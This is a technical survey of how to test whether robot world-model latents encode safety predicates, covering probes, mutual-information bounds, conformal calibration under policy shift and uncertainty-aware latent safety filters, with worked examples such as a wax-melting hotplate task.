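| Agent position, linear | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Agent position, network | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Block position, linear | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Block position, network | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Block angle, linear | 0.187 | 0.314 | 0.176 | 0.172 |
| Block angle, network | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

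Probes recover position easily from all four models. The block's angle is harder to recover, and which model looks better depends on the probe. Fast-LeWM is clearly worse than the original LeWM with a linear probe (0.314 against 0.187) but clearly better with a neural network probe (0.009 against 0.021). Gao and Xu conclude that their model, Fast-LeWM, keeps the angle in a less linear but more recoverable form, which fits the numbers they had. But when Yu and colleagues retrained LeWM, it scored 0.008 with a network probe, so most of Fast-LeWM's advantage may come from which run of LeWM it was compared with.

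Scores vary even more between laboratories. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM for 50 epochs instead of 10 and split their probing data by trajectory. Their linear probe predicted the block's angle with an error of 0.004, compared with 0.187 in the original table. Scores like these can be compared within one table, but hardly ever between tables.

Models with equal probing scores can also differ in usefulness. In a simpler navigation task, *LeWorldModel* reports the same linear probing error (0.008) for LeWM and an older model, PLDM, but LeWM reached its goal in 87% of trials and PLDM in 97%.

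### Regression scores and sharp thresholds

The Push-T and Atari tables report scores for continuous quantities, whereas a safety predicate depends on which side of a limit a quantity falls. Mean squared error and R² average over all frames, most of which may be far from the limit.

Suppose that the wax temperatures in a dataset have a standard deviation of 10°C, and a ridge probe predicts them with an R² of 0.99. Its typical error is then 1°C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, wax at 75°C will pass as safe in about one in 700 frames, but wax at 72.5°C will pass in 31% of them. These errors matter more if the wax is often near the 72°C limit, and a controller that heats wax efficiently will keep it there much of the time. If temperatures were spread evenly between 70°C and 74°C, a probe with the same 1°C error would have an R² of 0.25.

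A probe with a poor regression score can also be a good safety test. A probe that can't distinguish 20°C from 50°C but is exact above 65°C would have a low R² on a dataset of mostly cold pans, but it would still detect every hazard.

Correlation, which the JEPA tables print beside the squared error, is even less useful for checking a limit because it ignores constant offsets and errors of scale. If the limit is 72°C, a probe that reads every temperature 5°C too low has a correlation of 1 but misses every pan between 72°C and 77°C. An offset or scale error may also explain the agent-position results in the original Push-T table. The linear probe on DINO-WM, a model built on a pretrained image encoder, had the highest correlation of the three models tested (0.977) but by far the largest squared error (1.888, against 0.052 for LeWM).

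To compare the ridge and logistic probes on the safety predicate itself, the researcher converts the ridge probe's predictions into safe-or-unsafe labels, then counts each probe's missed hazards and false alarms on the same recordings.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A probe can miss information because it belongs to the wrong family, as at DIAMOND's decoder layer, or because its penalty is too weak. Zhang's linear probe failed to read the ball's horizontal position from raw pixels, but a linear probe on the output of IRIS's image encoder scored 0.83. The encoder works from those same pixels and cannot add information about the ball, so the pixels must have contained its position. The probe on raw pixels probably overfit. A 64 by 64 image supplies thousands of inputs, the penalty strength α stayed fixed at 1, and even shuffled labels produced scores near −0.5, whereas a probe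 with a strong enough penalty would have scored close to zero.

More flexible probes overfit more readily. In the *Delta-JEPA* experiments on a robot arm moving a cube, the linear probe on LeWM had an error of 1.262 when predicting the arm's joint velocities, while the neural network probe had an error of 4.765. Using the strongest probe therefore has to mean using the one that does best on validation recordings, which may be linear.

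Even a thorough search for a probe can underestimate the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues compared fixed word vectors with vectors from BERT, a language model that takes context into account. Under a mild assumption, BERT's vectors identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the fixed vectors do. But in Basque, the best of 50 networks left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT's vectors and 0.29 with the fixed vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the contradiction to finite training data.

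A probe may also fail on one trained encoder but succeed on another of the same design. In *LeWorldModel*, no probe recovered the cube's rotation about the vertical axis well from any of three models, and the paper suggests that compact latents struggle with fine rotation however they are trained. For PLDM, one of the three, the neural network probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.106 with the true angle. For another training run of PLDM, in *Delta-JEPA*, the correlation was 0.904.

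Before reporting that a latent lacks a predicate, a researcher should tune the penalty, try networks of several sizes, run the full-state baseline, and check that the data-size curve is flat. The researcher should also check the form of the target. For example, an angle in degrees jumps from 359 to 0 between neighbouring positions, so a probe should predict its sine and cosine instead. If every probe still fails, it is reasonable to assume for now that the predicate is absent. Proving this requires a safe state and an unsafe state that the encoder maps to the same latent, which a search through paired scenes can reveal.

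## Estimating mutual information between latent and predicate

A probe can score well on a rare hazard by labelling every frame safe, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much information a latent contains about the hazard. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the latent reduces uncertainty about the predicate, and a probe that ignores the latent gets no credit however common safe frames are. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the original version of the wax paper retitled in 2026, proposed using mutual information to predict whether a latent safety filter will work, but its results only partly support that use.

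### Entropy and the Barber–Agakov bound

Let Y be 1 in unsafe frames and 0 in safe ones, and let p be the share of unsafe frames. The entropy of Y is

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is the average uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the latent. It equals 1 bit if half the frames are unsafe, 0.469 bits if 10% are and 0.081 bits if 1% are. The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the latent Z, and mutual information is the difference:

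I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

It is zero if the label and the latent are independent, and equals H(Y) if the latent settles every label.

Computing H(Y) takes only a count of unsafe frames. Computing H(Y | Z) takes the true probability P(y | z) of each label given each latent, which nobody has. A probe supplies an approximation, Q(y | z). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ Q(y | z) over all frames, which splits into two parts:

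average of −log₂ Q(y | z) = average of −log₂ P(y | z) + average of log₂ [P(y | z) / Q(y | z)].

The first part is H(Y | Z). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and approximate probabilities, averaged over latents, and it is never negative. The probe's cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Y | Z), which gives

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces this bound to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) notes that the shortfall is exactly the average divergence. A better probe therefore always tightens the bound.

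### From a probe to an estimate

Kim and colleagues turn the bound into a recipe:

1. Freeze the encoder and fit a probe to the training recordings.
2. Calibrate the probe's probabilities on a second set of recordings.
3. Measure its cross-entropy on a third set.
4. Subtract the result from H(Y), then divide by H(Y).

The division puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes datasets with different shares of unsafe frames easier to compare.

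Calibration matters because cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that a network's probabilities can get worse even as its classification errors fall, and that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, is often the most effective. Temperature scaling divides the probe's logit, the number that the logistic function turns into a probability, by a single positive constant T. The researcher picks the T that minimises cross-entropy on the calibration recordings. Accuracy stays the same because dividing by T doesn't change the logit's sign.

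Overconfidence in the probe can greatly lower the estimate. Suppose half the frames are unsafe, and a probe labels 90% of frames correctly but always assigns 99.9% probability to its answer. Its cross-entropy is 0.998 bits, so the estimated information is almost zero. Dividing the logits by 3.14 leaves the labels unchanged but lowers the stated confidence to 90% and the cross-entropy to 0.469 bits, which raises the estimate to 0.531 bits.

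Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames are unsafe, so that H(Y) is 0.469 bits. One probe does not use the latent and assigns every frame a 10% probability of being unsafe. It labels every frame safe and is 90% accurate, but its cross-entropy is also 0.469 bits, so it recovers no information. Another probe flags 80 of the unsafe frames and 80 of the safe ones, which also makes it 90% accurate. If its probabilities match the true shares (50% of flagged frames are unsafe, and 2.4% of the rest), its cross-entropy is 0.296 bits, and it recovers 0.173 bits, or 37% of the entropy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe frames, also separates these probes, at 50% and 86%, but unlike the information estimate, it does not depend on how confident the probe was in each label.

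### The wax-melting experiment

For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained the world models on 180 trajectories in which a person moved the pan by remote control, only up and down. An infrared brightness limit of 0.75 defined the unsafe label, and the revised paper equates this limit with 72°C. The original version gives 77°C and a camera range of 57–72°C, but it probably swapped 72 and 77, since 72 is three-quarters of the way from 57 to 77.

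Part of the wax had usually melted visibly by the time it was too hot, so the colour images contained some information about safety. To measure how much, Kim and colleagues fitted linear probes to the image encoders' outputs on 40 new trajectories, using 32 for training, 4 for calibration and 4 for testing. The probe was 87.0% accurate with colour images alone and 96.9% accurate with infrared alone, but the colour probe's balanced accuracy was only 62.6%. If it recognised nearly every safe frame, it must have missed about three-quarters of the unsafe ones. The normalised information was 0.221 for colour and 0.801 for infrared.

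Kim and colleagues argue that information separates adequate from inadequate latents more sharply than accuracy does. This is clearly true of plain accuracy but less clear for balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a probe with no skill. If balanced accuracy is rescaled so that chance is zero, the 62.6% becomes 0.25, close to the information score.

In a simulated counterpart, a vehicle heated up while it was on a hot plate but looked burnt in colour images only after it left. Colour images scored 0.182 on mutual information, which showed the problem more clearly than their balanced accuracy of 73.8%, or 0.48 after rescaling. Infrared images scored 0.909 on mutual information, and the two cameras together scored slightly lower, at 0.903. Adding a camera cannot remove information from the observations, so the encoder or the probe must have lost a little. The filter trained on colour images kept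 the vehicle on the plate, where the damage never became visible, while the filter with both cameras drove it off in time.

Kim and colleagues then ran three filters on the real robot, 20 times each. The controller under supervision held the pan over the hotplate, and the filter had to take over before the wax overheated. The first filter's world model received only colour images, and the second's received both colour and infrared images. The third's also received only colour images, but its decoder had to reconstruct the infrared image during training, so the robot needed no infrared camera when the filter was running.

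| World model | Normalised information | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter took over (limit 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.221 | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | 0.853 | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour input, infrared reconstructed in training | 0.15 | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

Reconstructing infrared images did not increase the information in the encoder's output, but the third filter still lifted the pan every time. On average, it took over earlier than the filter with an infrared camera, and the temperature at which it took over varied more.

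### Information as a predictor of safe control

The first two rows of the table are consistent with information predicting safety, but the third is not. The difference between 0.221 and 0.15 means little with four test recordings, whereas the difference between 3 lifts and 20 is far too large to be chance variation across trials. However, each row comes from one trained policy, which Kim and colleagues chose as the best of several saved during training, so the trials do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

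Kim and colleagues explain the result by separating when to intervene from how. Deciding when requires an estimate of the wax's current temperature, which the third model lacked, and its scattered intervention temperatures are consistent with that. To decide how, a model only needs to predict that lifting the pan is safer than leaving it, which is true at any temperature. A dynamics model can learn this from infrared images during training and store it in its weights, where a probe on the latent would not find it. The third model's rollouts did predict safety outcomes well, with an F1 of 0.943 compared with 0.986 for the model that received infrared images. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the benefit came from a better latent or better dynamics.

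The choice of vector complicates the comparison because the probes read the encoder's output for the current image, whereas the filter reads a recurrent latent that also summarises earlier images and actions. That latent could in principle contain information about the temperature, based on how long the pan has been on the hotplate. Computing an information score for the recurrent latent would test this, and the score might be higher than 0.15.

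There is also a theoretical reason to expect safe behaviour at low information. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, prove an upper limit on the reward that any controller can earn with a given sensor. The limit depends on the information the sensor provides about the state and on the reward of the best blind policy, meaning one that ignores the sensor. For a single decision that either succeeds or fails, the controller's success rate r must satisfy

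r log₂(r/b) + (1 − r) log₂[(1 − r)/(1 − b)] ≤ I,

where b is the blind policy's success rate and I is the information in bits. If the blind policy succeeds half the time, a sensor providing 0.1 bits allows at most about 68%. If the blind policy succeeds 95% of the time, the same 0.1 bits sets no limit below 100%.

In the wax task, the robot can prevent overheating without any sensor by lifting the pan immediately, so low information does not rule out perfect safety. If the robot also has to keep the wax hot for as long as possible, this policy does worse and information about temperature becomes useful again. The inequality requires the true mutual information or an upper bound on it, but a probe provides a lower bound, so a low estimate cannot prove that a sensor is inadequate.

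Planning experiments also show a weak link between what probes recover and how well a robot acts. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2026) compares four versions of LeWM trained on Push-T. The versions' linear-probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in R², but their planning success ranged from 49% to 93%. The planner chose actions whose predicted latent lay closest to the goal's latent, so it needed latent distances that ranked actions correctly. A probe can succeed even when those distances rank actions badly. The rank correlation between latent distance and true distance from the goal was 0.28 for the original model and 0.41–0.42 for the three versions also trained to recover the robot's actions. Ranking explains only part of the improvement, because two versions with almost the same correlation succeeded in 64% and 93% of trials.

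### Weak probes and small samples

A low estimate can mean that the latent contains little information about the predicate or that the probe is poor. The wax estimates came from linear probes trained on 32 recordings, so some of the missing 78% for colour images may be recoverable. A large shortfall is physically plausible here, but for a hazard that should be visible, the checks from the previous section (stronger probes, tuned penalties and a flat data-size curve) are needed before concluding that the latent lacks the information.

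Sampling adds error in both directions, so a measured score can even exceed the true information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a margin for the cross-entropy of a fixed model on N independent samples. With 95% confidence, it is at most

F × √(ln 40 / 2N),

where F is the largest possible loss on one sample. If a probe never assigns any label less than 1% probability, F is 6.6 bits, and 10,000 independent frames give a margin of 0.09 bits. Frames from one recording are far from independent, however. Counting each of the four wax test recordings as one sample gives a margin of 4.5 bits, when the label contains at most 1. This worst-case formula is very loose, but it shows why a score from four recordings should not carry three decimal places.

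The main theorem by McAllester and Stratos concerns much larger quantities of information. If a method's lower bounds hold with 99% confidence for every distribution, then at least 96% of the time the bound it computes from N samples will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. This is because N samples cannot distinguish a distribution with a vast number of rare values from one with only a fixed multiple of N² values, since in both cases each rare value will probably turn up at most once. A bound that has to hold for both cannot exceed the entropy of the smaller one, which grows only as 2 ln N. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. The limit does not affect a safety predicate, which has at most one bit, but it does affect anyone who hopes to guarantee that a latent keeps everything in an image and therefore every predicate an engineer might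 later care about.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) compared estimators on data whose mutual information was known and found that none was best overall. Estimators that train a network to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when information was low, but failed when it was high. Nearest-neighbour methods did better in low dimensions and became impractical on raw images. One test makes a single outcome dominate, which increases the variance of the quantity being averaged, and rare hazards have the same effect. If 1% of frames are unsafe, a perfect probe gets 82% of its information from that 1%, so an estimate from 1,000 frames depends mostly on ten of them.

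### Usable information

Processing data cannot add information about the predicate (the data processing inequality), so no training method can make a latent contain more information about the wax's temperature than the robot's observations and past actions do. Yet a good encoder makes some quantities easier to predict. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, because a reader with unlimited computation could recover the text from it. But it is nearly useless to a reader who cannot break the code, so decrypting it creates usable information for that reader.

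Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a family V of permitted predictors:

I_V(Z → Y) = (lowest cross-entropy in V without Z) − (lowest cross-entropy in V with Z).

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is proportional to R², so the ridge probes of the previous section also measured usable information. For families of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√N. The family must include predictors that ignore Z, so the true value is never negative. A held-out estimate can still fall below zero if the probe has overfitted.

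The wax recipe therefore gives a lower bound, possibly a loose one, on the total information the latent carries about the predicate. It also estimates how much of that information a linear read-out can use, with error only from fitting and sampling. The linear estimate suits an engineer who will install a linear monitor, and the lower bound suits one deciding whether to buy an infrared camera.

The linear probe on the third wax model's encoder recovered no more than before. Usable information could still explain the model's results if infrared reconstruction made faint signs of heat easier to read, but any such gain must be in the recurrent latent or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

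### What an average in bits leaves out

A latent can score highly even if it cannot distinguish many unsafe frames from safe ones. Suppose again that 10% of frames are unsafe, and that the normalised information is 0.9. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.047 bits per frame. The latent might determine every label except in 4.7% of frames, where safe and unsafe are equally likely. Those frames contain 23% of all hazards. They may also lie close to the 72°C limit, where a filter has to make its decision, but the average would not show whether they do.

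Scoring frames one at a time recovers some of this detail. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of usable information, which can be negative for a single example. If 10% of frames are unsafe and the probe gives an unsafe frame a 2% chance of being unsafe, that frame scores log₂(0.02/0.10), or −2.3 bits. The score is negative because the probe, using the latent, gave the correct label a lower probability than the base rate does. Sorting the test frames from lowest to highest score puts the most misleading ones first for inspection.

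Mootz and colleagues measure the share of safe actions a robot would have to give up, rather than bits of mutual information. They group logged actions into cells with similar latents and similar actions, then compute the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. To accept no logged hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe actions. In the maze experiment, the overlap was 96–97% for the world model's latent and 44–46% for the latent of a separate encoder trained on safety labels. Classifiers trained on the two latents can make finer distinctions than the cells allow. When both were set to accept about 2% of hazards, the classifier on the world model's latent refused 30% of safe actions and the one on the separate encoder's latent refused 16%.

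The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For the separate encoder, it fell from about 53% to 37% as the number of latent cells rose from 50 to 200. One mislabelled hazard also adds every safe action in its cell to the overlap. Like mutual information, the overlap is a single figure for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show differences between hazards. The filter on the world model's latent accepted 1.8% of hazards overall but 15.3% of those caused by the block, the one obstacle the latent did not retain.

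## Testing under new policies and with rare unsafe states

A probe's score measures its performance on the states in the test recordings. The policy that chose the robot's actions affects which states appear there and how often. For example, the maze filter in the previous section missed hazards caused by the block far more often than other hazards. If a new planner took the ball past the block more often, the overall miss rate would rise, even with the same latent and filter.

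A planner can also find the read-out's mistakes by searching, because it compares many action sequences and picks the one that best serves its task among those the read-out classifies as safe. Suppose it considers 1,000 independent plans, each with a 0.1% chance of being a hazard that the read-out classifies as safe. The chance that at least one of them is such a hazard is 63%. If dangerous shortcuts are the quickest plans, the planner will pick one whenever it is available, so a read-out that misclassifies one plan in 1,000 this way could let through a hazard in most rounds of planning.

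### The density-ratio bound

Let d_old(x) be the share of time that the data-collecting policy spends in state x, and d_new(x) the share that the new policy spends there. Suppose that no state becomes more than C times as frequent, so d_new(x) ≤ C × d_old(x) for every x. Summing over the states that the read-out misjudges gives

new error rate = Σ d_new(x) ≤ C × Σ d_old(x) = C × old error rate.

If the old error rate is 0.1% and no state becomes more than 50 times as frequent, the new error rate can be as high as 5%. It reaches 5% only if every misjudged state becomes 50 times as frequent. A change of route unrelated to the read-out's mistakes would rarely do that, but a planner that exploits those mistakes could come close. If the read-out also takes the action as input, x stands for a state and an action together.

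Researchers who study learning from recorded data call C a concentrability coefficient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the largest ratio between the density of states and actions under the best policy and their density in the data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) recounts that many earlier results needed a limit on this ratio for every possible policy. Competing with one policy requires the data to cover only the states and actions that policy visits. Likewise, in a safety test, a team that will deploy one fixed planner needs C only for that planner, while a team that keeps retraining needs it for every planner it might produce.

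If the new policy visits a state that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that in this case the data alone cannot support consistent policy improvement. The data alone also cannot support a safety score for the new policy.

### Missing escapes and missing hazards

Gaps in the data can make a safety filter too cautious or too permissive, depending on what is missing. Nakamura and colleagues showed how a filter can become too cautious, using their simulated car, which had to avoid a round obstacle. They first trained a world model on 2,000 trajectories of random steering. The resulting filter wrongly marked 0.3% of all states as safe, and these made up about 1.4% of the unsafe states. They then trained a second world model on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The new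 filter marked states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to avoid the obstacle. They show this on a map of the unsafe states and give no error rate.

The second filter was too cautious because the value function takes the best result over all available actions, so removing an escape can only lower the value. Removing a hazard from the data makes a filter less cautious instead. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a case where the recordings never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When an imagined rollout took the car into that region, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place.

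Seo and colleagues then measured the effect with a single obstacle of the same size as before. They trained a world model on 1,000 trajectories from an expert driver that avoided every doomed state, plus 50 random trajectories. A standard latent safety filter built on this model misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.4% in the earlier experiment with random steering. Although the figures come from separate experiments, the difference is large enough to suggest that careful driving makes poor training data for a safety filter.

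This filter's average driving result hid the problem. The filter kept the car safe for 98% of roughly 10,000 starting states in which safety was possible, but for only 63% of 181 starting states in which the car was heading for the obstacle. A planner that drove close to obstacles to save time would put the car in the second kind of state far more often.

### How many unsafe states a test needs

Rare hazards are hard to test for even without a change of policy. If a read-out misses a share m of unsafe states, the chance that it detects all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. After a test with no misses, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

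Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 unsafe states with no misses. If one step in 10,000 is unsafe, the robot needs 30 million steps to encounter that many, or 23 days of continuous running at 15 steps per second. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 unsafe states.

These figures assume that the unsafe states are independent, but frames from one incident are not. Suppose each spill stays in view for 30 frames. A test set with 3,000 unsafe frames then contains only 100 spills, and a read-out that catches all of them has shown a miss rate below 3% of spills, rather than 0.1%. If errors on frames of the same spill are related but not identical, a common approximation for the effective number of frames is

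n / (1 + (b − 1)r),

where b is the number of frames per incident and r is the correlation between errors within an incident. With b = 30 and r = 0.9, the 3,000 frames count as about 111.

### Conformal calibration step by step

The calculation above tests a read-out whose threshold is already fixed. Conformal calibration uses held-out hazards to choose the threshold, and it can work with fewer of them. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems for drivers and robots. The basic version has four steps:

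1. Choose a score that is lower in more dangerous states, such as the predicted safety margin.
2. Collect n held-out hazards, ideally one per recording, and compute their scores.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the highest acceptable miss rate.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score is at or below the threshold.

For a miss rate of 2% and 49 hazards, k is 50 × 0.98 = 49, so the threshold is the highest of the 49 scores. If the 49 hazards are overheated pans of wax and the highest predicted margin is +3°C, the alarm sounds whenever the predicted margin is 3°C or less. The system misses a new hazard only if its score is higher than all 49 scores. Each of the 50 hazards is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 50.

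With fewer than 49 hazards, k is larger than n, so the only way to guarantee a 2% miss rate is to sound the alarm every time. Luo and colleagues find that about 1.5/ε − 1 hazards, or 74 for a 2% miss rate, are enough in practice to keep false alarms low.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Fewest hazards for conformal calibration | Independent hazards with no misses, for 95% confidence | Steps to meet the latter, at one hazard per 10,000 |
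|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 590,000 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 1.5 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 30 million |

Conformal calibration needs about a third as many hazards because it gives a weaker guarantee. The 2% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 49 hazards that a team might have collected. For any one set, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds m is (1 − m)⁴⁹, so about one set in 20 produces a threshold that misses more than 5.9% of hazards. A team with only one calibration set can't tell whether its threshold is one of these.

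Luo and colleagues compare their method with a general statistical bound that would need about 3,700 hazards to establish a 2% miss rate with 95% confidence. This comparison overstates the saving, since 149 hazards are enough if the read-out misses none of them.

One study used a public driving dataset of 952 scenes, taking one trajectory from each because cars in the same scene affect each other. With only 50–70 unsafe examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. In a grasping task with a target miss rate of 5%, the miss rate was 5% and the false alarm rate was 11%. When random numbers replaced the grasping score, the miss rate still met the guarantee, but the system gave false alarms in 90–95% of safe cases.

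A latent that contains no information about a hazard can still pass conformal calibration, because the method can lower the miss rate by raising more alarms. A calibrated probe's miss rate is therefore evidence about the latent only when it is reported with a false-alarm rate.

### How a new policy breaks the guarantee

The 1-in-50 argument requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration hazards and the new hazard is equally likely. Luo and colleagues shuffled their data before each of 100 splits into calibration and test sets, so their experiments met this condition.

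The method sets its threshold using only hazards, so a change in how often hazards occur does not affect its limit on the average miss rate. If a new planner meets the same kinds of hazard ten times as often, the system still misses at most 2% of them on average, though misses per hour rise tenfold. The 2% limit no longer applies if the kinds of hazard change, and if hazards with high scores become up to 50 times as common among all hazards, the density-ratio bound allows the miss rate to rise to 100%.

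The robot's surroundings can also react to the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that learns how pedestrians cross in front of it while it drives slowly. If a new policy accelerates harder, pedestrians cross differently, and the old recordings no longer show how they behave. Each policy update therefore breaks exchangeability. Installing a safety filter can break it too, because the filter's recovery actions may take the robot into states that the calibration recordings don't contain.

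### Reweighting and retesting

One remedy is to weight each calibration hazard by its density ratio, d_new/d_old, and compute the threshold from the weighted scores. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reviews such methods, including some for policies that change repeatedly. It reports that their use has been limited because the weights are hard to evaluate, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, which would include a latent space with hundreds of coordinates.

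Even correct weights can leave little usable data. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each hazard. If 48 hazards have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 3.8, and the threshold depends heavily on that one recording. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of hazard missing from the calibration set.

A more direct remedy is to run the new planner and test the read-out on that planner's trajectories. Each update then requires a new set of hazard examples, which takes longer to collect when the planner avoids most hazards. An active filter also makes it impossible to tell whether a blocked action would have caused a failure, unless a simulator can replay the situation without the filter.

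Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues keep a guarantee valid as the policy changes. They start with a policy that stays far from pedestrians, run it, and use conformal calibration to find how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. Before changing the policy, they increase this distance by the most the change could alter a pedestrian's path. After running the new policy, they calibrate again.

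This procedure requires a starting policy already known to be safe and a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car, which is hard to establish for real people. It also requires many runs, because its formula subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the acceptable failure rate, where n is the number of runs and δ is the chance that the calibration is wrong. If the acceptable failure rate and δ are both 5%, each policy needs about 600 runs before the formula gives a usable threshold.

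Engineers can also monitor a running robot for signs that the calibration data no longer apply. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests tracking how unusual each new example is compared with the collected ones, and separating the data when evidence of a shift builds up. The paper also suggests making the calibrated region less sensitive to shifts by removing features that are likely to change, such as dropping velocity and keeping position. Dropping velocity would be a mistake for the two cars approaching a wall, because whether each car can stop depends on its speed.

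### Searching for failures

Staging hazards is much quicker than waiting for them. Conformal calibration allows staging because it doesn't depend on how often hazards occur, but the staged hazards must resemble those the planner will encounter. Testers can also search for states that the world model handles badly. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied a 350-million-parameter model trained on 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks. They define hallucination as a rollout that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen.

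The paper argues that poor data coverage is the main cause of hallucination, and it proposes three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the latent has changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts as the model generates it step by step. The third measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random numbers. On about 9,000 held-out clips from the training tasks, each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality.

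Hansen and Wang then used the first signal to collect data. The model generated several trajectories, and the simulated robot carried out the one with the strongest warning signal. After fine-tuning on 50 such trajectories for each of ten new tasks, the average planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model was fine-tuned on data from random actions instead, the score fell to 0.228, and with data from experts or human players it rose to 0.362. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

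These scores measure task success, and the experiment did not count missed hazards. A safety team could run a similar search among states that its read-out classifies as safe. Each miss would prove that the read-out has a gap and could be added to the training data. However, the share of misses among the states found would not estimate the planner's miss rate, because the search deliberately picks difficult states. To estimate that rate, the team would need a fresh sample from the planner.

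### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Seo and colleagues use a similar warning signal inside the safety filter. They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent and measure how much the networks disagree, using a formula that separates disagreement caused by lack of data from ordinary randomness. If the disagreement about an imagined step is above a threshold, the filter treats that step as a failure, so the value function steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

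Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration. For each held-out trajectory, they find the disagreement level that only 5% of its steps exceed. In one task with 100 such trajectories, they used the 96th smallest of these levels as the threshold. On average, at least 95% of new trajectories from the same distribution will then have no more than 5% of their steps flagged as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms about familiar steps but not missed hazards, since the calibration set contains no unfamiliar hazards.

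In the experiment with the expert driver, the addition lowered the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 30% to 5%. The success rate from the 181 difficult starting states rose from 63% to 82%, while the rate over all starting states fell slightly, from 98% to 97%.

The threshold strongly affects how many unsafe states the filter misses. In another test, none of the training trajectories entered the forbidden region, so the filter could detect that region only as unfamiliar. With the calibrated threshold, it classified 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 56%.

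Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with a standard latent safety filter and 20% with theirs. Their filter was more cautious, overriding the arm's controller 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the standard filter, and the share of trials that ended with the task unfinished rose from 1% to 8%.

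### Adaptive calibration

Disagreement between networks reveals a lack of data, but it does not always reveal a change in physics. In Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone experiment, disagreement stayed low even when the car sped up, because all the networks had learned from the same recordings and made the same mistake. This is compatible with the strong correlations Hansen and Wang found, because their test clips came from tasks whose physics had not changed since training.

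Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's error directly at each step by comparing the latent the model predicted with the latent the encoder computes from the next observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter behaves almost like a standard one.

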